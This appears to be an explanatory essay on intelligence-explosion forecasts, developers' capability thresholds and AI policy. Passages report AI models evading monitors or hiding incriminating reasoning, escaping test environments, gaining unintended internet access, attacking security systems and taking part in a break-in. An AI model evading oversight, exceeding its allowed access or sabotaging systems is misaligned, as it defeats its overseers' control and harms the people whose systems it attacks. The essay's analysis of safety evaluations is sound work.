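The weaker assumption is that returns would stay as high. The historical returns came while computing power was growing rapidly, and there is evidence that many improvements to AI software have their full effect only when developers also train larger models. If so, millions of AI researchers sharing today's chips would soon run short of improvements they could use. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Hinton and his co-authors accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns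 could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome the last two.

News reports sometimes omitted these conditions. The summary of 董's article mentions full automation but not the need for returns to research to hold up. It also puts the five-week figure next to Anthropic's 26% and the hacking by more than a thousand AI agents. The 26% does not mean that AI is a quarter of the way to an explosion, because the remaining work may be much harder to automate. The hacking is evidence against the claim that present risk is low, but it has no bearing on whether returns to research are above 1.

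Hinton wrote on X on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. He is well placed to notice such a change. The fact that some of his co-authors are academics is also some evidence of it, since academics had been more sceptical than company researchers in the 2025 interviews, but people who sign a warning are not a representative sample of their field.

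### An acceleration limited to AI research

Even a real explosion in AI research might not quickly produce AI that is better at everything else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes what it calls the "natural inference" that superintelligence in every field will arrive shortly after AI research is automated. This inference is another bridge premise, because it assumes that skill at improving AI carries over to other work.

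Cunningham and colleagues explain that AI could advance quickly in software, mathematics and the efficiency of training code, where answers can be checked quickly and easily, yet remain ordinary at work where feedback is slow or the necessary data is scarce. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case the singularity sceptics would have been wrong about AI research, but the not-soon claim could still be right about the economy. However, a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in every other field.

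Progress could also speed up briefly and then slow. If a piece of training software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Fast gains on the easiest parts of AI research are therefore weak evidence that the field as a whole will keep accelerating.

### Dates and forecasts

The four main publications make different claims about the present, about dates and about an explosion.

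| Publication | The present | Dates | An explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI speeds up the company's research, but cannot yet build its own successor | Tasks that take a person weeks could be within reach in 2027, if the trend holds | AI that builds its successors is plausible but not inevitable; people will probably keep setting the direction for now |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | AI can do the work of a research intern | Aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | No forecast; the company does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely |
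| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Feedback is growing but probably can't sustain itself | None | Possible if feedback strengthens and bottlenecks don't stop it |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, September 2026 | AI is rapidly automating AI research | Some experts think full automation could come within the next few years | Could follow full automation |

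OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, not a forecast, and Pachocki has mixed feelings about reaching that target quickly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, in the same week OpenAI published its figures, he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives part of his reasoning. The tasks that AI could complete had grown from about 30 seconds of human work in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, and much of what AI researchers do consists of tasks that take a few hours. This is a good reason to expect AI to take over many more of those tasks, but a weaker reason to expect full automation, because choosing what to work on is not a task of a few hours with a clear end.

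Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's June article and, with 21 others, the September paper, which relies partly on Anthropic's figures. The three sources are therefore not independent evidence.

His 60% is also not the chance of an explosion. If someone accepts it and gives such a system a 30% chance of setting off an explosion, the chance of an explosion by this route is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. The 30% is only an illustration. The companies' figures on code and agents are much better evidence for the 60% than for any estimate of the chance that such a system would set off an explosion.

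## Safety thresholds and laws that test the claims separately

Clark's 60% is one person's forecast, and a policy that depended on it would lose the support of people who forecast something else. Capability thresholds avoid this problem. They are levels of ability, named in a developer's policy or a law, at which stated safeguards are required. People who expect AI to reach a threshold next year and people who expect it in 2060 can accept the same rule, because most of the burden comes only when a model reaches the threshold.

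Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. The company names a dangerous ability and the stricter safeguards it would require, then tests each new model for that ability. It runs these tests without the filters it adds to its products, to see what the model itself can do. If the model has the ability, the company applies those safeguards.

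### Anthropic's verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

A system card is the test report a developer publishes with a new model. The September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a separate verdict on each kind of danger, and Anthropic (2026) summarises these verdicts on its Transparency Hub. The definitions below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | What the AI must be able to do | Verdict on Opus 5.5 | Claim it tests |
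|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic treats it as reached | Low-present-risk claim |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 | Not reached | Low-present-risk claim |
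| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely and can't be undone | It applies, but Anthropic judges the risk low | Low-present-risk claim |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Not reached | No-singularity claim and, less directly, not-soon claim |

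The first verdict is a precaution. Anthropic isn't sure that Opus 5.5 could help a beginner make a known weapon, but it can no longer make a strong case that its models couldn't. They pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and slower laboratory trials tend to finish after more powerful models have come out, as happened with the trial of 153 novices described earlier. Anthropic therefore adds filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Reaching the threshold doesn't show that the product is dangerous, because the danger to the public also depends on the filters.

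More direct evidence supports the second verdict. Experts who tried to develop new weapons with the model found that it struggled to produce original ideas. It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made mistakes that users without specialist knowledge didn't notice. Anthropic still restricts access to some biology research that could be used for both useful and harmful purposes.

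In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had assessed a comparable model, Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" because of what it had learned about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests, including the break-ins described earlier. Those break-ins dated back to April, so Anthropic had been too confident in July about events that had already happened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out that models in these tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI led it to review its records.

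In separate tests of whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a hidden task, monitors that could read its reasoning almost always caught it. When monitors couldn't read its reasoning, it succeeded 49% of the time in one test. The "low" verdict therefore depends heavily on models continuing to reason in text that people and monitoring programs can follow. In another evaluation, designed to tempt the model to leave its computer environment, it tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts as minor, and the model reported each one afterwards.

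A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI could plausibly have helped to double the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic had not seen a sustained doubling caused by AI. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score 85%.

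Mowshowitz reports that a model Anthropic keeps for internal use scored higher, at 62.8%, on what appears to be the same test. A reader who wants to know how close AI is to automating research should therefore look at the company's risk reports, which cover internal models, as well as the cards for its products.

If a model reached the research threshold, one of the preconditions for an intelligence explosion would be in place, or nearly so, but this would not prove that an explosion was coming. If Anthropic's models haven't reached the threshold, that is good evidence that an explosion driven by them hasn't started, but weak evidence about whether one would follow full automation.

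None of the four thresholds directly tests the claim that transformative AI is not coming soon. The research threshold comes closest, because the policy also mentions energy, robotics and weapons development. AI that automated all the research in those fields would nearly fit Karnofsky's first description of transformative AI. But Anthropic currently tests only AI research. A model could reach both weapons thresholds, or neither, whether transformative AI is five years away or fifty.

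### OpenAI's Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. It began releasing Astra two days later.

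OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected real-world systems without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file, and gained full control of an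 operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI could still release Astra under the designation, but it had to strengthen the safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough. The company delayed parts of the model's development, limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and added monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these monitors may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

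In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would work about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI needs its other layers of protection as well as the model's refusals.

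In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. These findings make its good behaviour harder to verify, although they come largely from tests with instructions of this kind.

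Astra's designation is strong evidence against the claim that systems under test pose little present risk. It is weaker evidence about the public product, because that product's risk depends on safeguards whose failures may take time to appear. It is hardly relevant to the claims about transformative AI timelines and the singularity, since a model can be excellent at finding security flaws but ordinary at running a business or choosing research problems.

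### Companies that set and judge their own thresholds

Companies write these thresholds, decide whether their models have reached them and can change them afterwards. This gives them a reason to set a threshold just above their latest model's capabilities. They may also benefit from a frightening label, because it advertises how powerful a product is. These motives don't show that a particular decision is wrong, and both companies made announcements in August that were awkward for them.

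Anthropic's 24 February 2026 rewrite of its policy is the clearest example of the problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version dropped that commitment. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

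In its own announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act;
- the political climate had turned against regulation, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress;
- one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably need help from national security agencies.

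The third reason rests on a collective-action problem. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is plausible, but it assumes that rivals would not slow down in response and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer overall. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

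The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations only in some situations where it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. It also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and a risk report every three to six months.

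Karnofsky, who wrote the definition of transformative AI quoted at the start, now works at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he defended the change in a personal capacity, arguing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped trusting any AI company's safety promises.

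Four more versions had followed by July. Mowshowitz notes that the definition for new biological weapons is now narrower because it depends only on whether AI can replace scarce experts. A model that made such weapons easier to develop in some other way might not count. He expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. He thinks they should honour thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because a commitment has little value if the company that made it can decide that a case doesn't count.

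Tests that can't establish that a model has passed a threshold often can't rule it out either, so Anthropic's first reason also casts some doubt on its reassuring verdicts. Outside checks would help, and METR's tests supported the research verdict on Opus 5.5. But the trust that can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports didn't request one for the report published in August. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make a safety case and whether that case is good enough.

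### Laws and measures sorted by claim

Governments can act on the dangers of AI without taking a position on all three claims. The table shows which claim matters most to each kind of measure.

| Measure | What the case for it mainly depends on | What else affects the case |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reporting | Serious risk from present systems | They become more valuable if transformative AI is near |
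| Research and institutions that take years to build | The spread of possible arrival dates | How much they would achieve if finished in time |
| Slowing automated AI research | The chance of an intelligence explosion | A temporary acceleration could also justify it; so could present incidents, if they show that developers are losing control |

Laws on audits and incident reporting include Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. A legislator who thinks AGI is fifty years away and an intelligence explosion is impossible could still vote for such laws after the break-in at Hugging Face. But reporting rules are limited because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and an audit of its monitoring beforehand might have helped more than a reporting rule.

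The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The value of this requirement also depends partly on the future, because a framework is most useful if later models are more dangerous than today's.

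The definition of "catastrophic" also affects which claim a law depends on. SB 53 covers the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack using an existing model could do that much harm. In Anthropic's policy, the same word refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Someone who doubts that today's AI could cause a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense may still have good reason to support the law.

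In July 2026 the EU postponed a separate set of duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties address the kind of present harm that Acemoglu wrote about, and the case for them has never depended on superintelligence.

President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Its full title refers to "Super Intelligence", but present risk alone would justify all three measures. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it has the same weakness as the companies' own policies.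 Its effect will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether they can publish their findings.

### Proposals to slow automated AI research

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for slowing the automation of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

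Amodei's steps don't all depend on the same claim. Embedded evaluators would be useful even if AI never improved again, because they could catch the faults that companies missed in 2026. Coordination on pace would delay companies and cost them money, and the case for it is strongest if AI research might otherwise accelerate beyond anyone's control. Global cooperation could help catch faults or control the pace, depending on what countries agreed to do.

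The formula for P(H) at the start shows how much the chance of an explosion matters. With its illustrative numbers, transformative AI with an explosion has a 6% chance, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 20%. A slowdown that halved the 20% and changed nothing else would reduce the total risk by 0.6 percentage points. Transformative AI without an explosion has a 24% chance. A research programme that cut the chance of catastrophe in that case from 5% to 4% would reduce the total risk by 0.24 points, less than half as much.

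For someone who puts the chance of an explosion, given transformative AI, at 2% instead of 20%, the slowdown is worth only 0.06 points and the research programme about 0.29. Two people who differ only on this estimate can therefore reasonably disagree about which to support first.

This calculation leaves out what a slowdown might achieve if there is no explosion. Ord thinks an explosion is unlikely but still supports a moratorium on superintelligence, partly because a temporary acceleration could outpace safety work. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because, under a moratorium, development would resume only if society decided there was a good case for it. The limit could be a ceiling on capability, a cap on its annual growth or a restriction on the computing power companies use for automated AI research.

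Ord also recognises that a moratorium could backfire. Companies might keep buying chips and stop just short of the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ended. He suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. But a long moratorium might discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain as people got used to it. Which effect would be stronger is hard to predict and would depend largely on whether governments could detect cheating.

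### The administration's case against slowing down

The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Sacks made a more detailed case, described earlier, based largely on the race with China and the danger of concentrating power in a few companies.

The concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on any of the three claims. The argument about China depends on what the race is for. If the aim is to sell chips and models, a slowdown could be costly however far away AGI is. If the aim is a decisive military or scientific lead, the argument is strongest for someone who expects AI to transform technology soon and quickly. By Cotra's measure, a six-month lead in AI becomes a large technological lead only if AI greatly speeds up science, and an official who calls AGI a distraction can't also count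 on that speedup.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and the administration rejected a slowdown for similar reasons, since both fear that restraint would help less careful rivals. Anthropic concludes that developers need common rules, while the administration concludes that America should keep going. The administration's conclusion also depends on the assumption that an enforceable agreement with China is out of reach.

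Ord disputes that premise. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cut bombers in half on the runway and pulled the halves apart so that the other side's spy planes could see they had been destroyed. He thinks two countries could reduce their stocks of AI chips in similar matching steps. The example shows that an unlikely method of verification can work once both sides want an agreement, but chips are much easier to hide than bombers. He also argues that racing is itself dangerous, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack first.

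### Ord's advice on planning for uncertain dates

People who work on AI risk also have to decide whether to start projects that will take years. Ord begins his answer with how little anyone knows about when transformative AI will arrive. He worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" will feel free to assume the most convenient date. He compares the minister to the leader of a town near a volcano, where some experts think an eruption could come within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, although they will be useless if the volcano erupts before they are finished.

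The obvious objection to long projects is that AI may arrive first. Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose 20%, or even 50%, of its expected value for this reason. Let the value of a short project be 1, and suppose it loses nothing to early arrival. Let m be how many times as much the long project would achieve if AI didn't arrive early, and q the share of its expected value lost to early arrival. The long project is better if

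m(1 − q) > 1

With m = 10 and q = 0.5, the long project is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 times as much as the short one. The short project would be the better choice only if the long one lost more than 90% of its original value. If the long project would achieve only twice as much as the short one, a 50% loss would make them equal.

Ord's own forecast suggests a loss near the lower of his two figures. In July 2026 he gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within about three years and a 50% chance by 2038. A straight line between those points gives about a 19% chance within five years. If the project also needed two years after completion to have any effect, the chance of transformative AI arriving first would be about 28%, and a project ten times as good would still be worth about seven short projects.

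Somebody with a much earlier forecast could reach the same conclusion. Even at a 70% chance that AI arrives too soon, the long project would be worth three short ones. The assumption that a successful long project is worth ten short ones is more doubtful than the forecast, because people tend to overestimate what their own ambitious projects will achieve. Ord also agrees that short projects are more concrete, have fewer people working on them, and help in the period when society is least prepared. A long project has to be valuable enough to outweigh these advantages.

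Ord's examples of work that takes years include treaties, new approaches to alignment, institutions for a world with little work left for people, and senior careers in government. He wants governments and the people working on AI safety to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible period, while individuals specialise in what they are well placed to do rather than all dividing their time between early and late dates. For example, someone who can improve the testing of next year's models should keep doing that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it because transformative AI might arrive in three.
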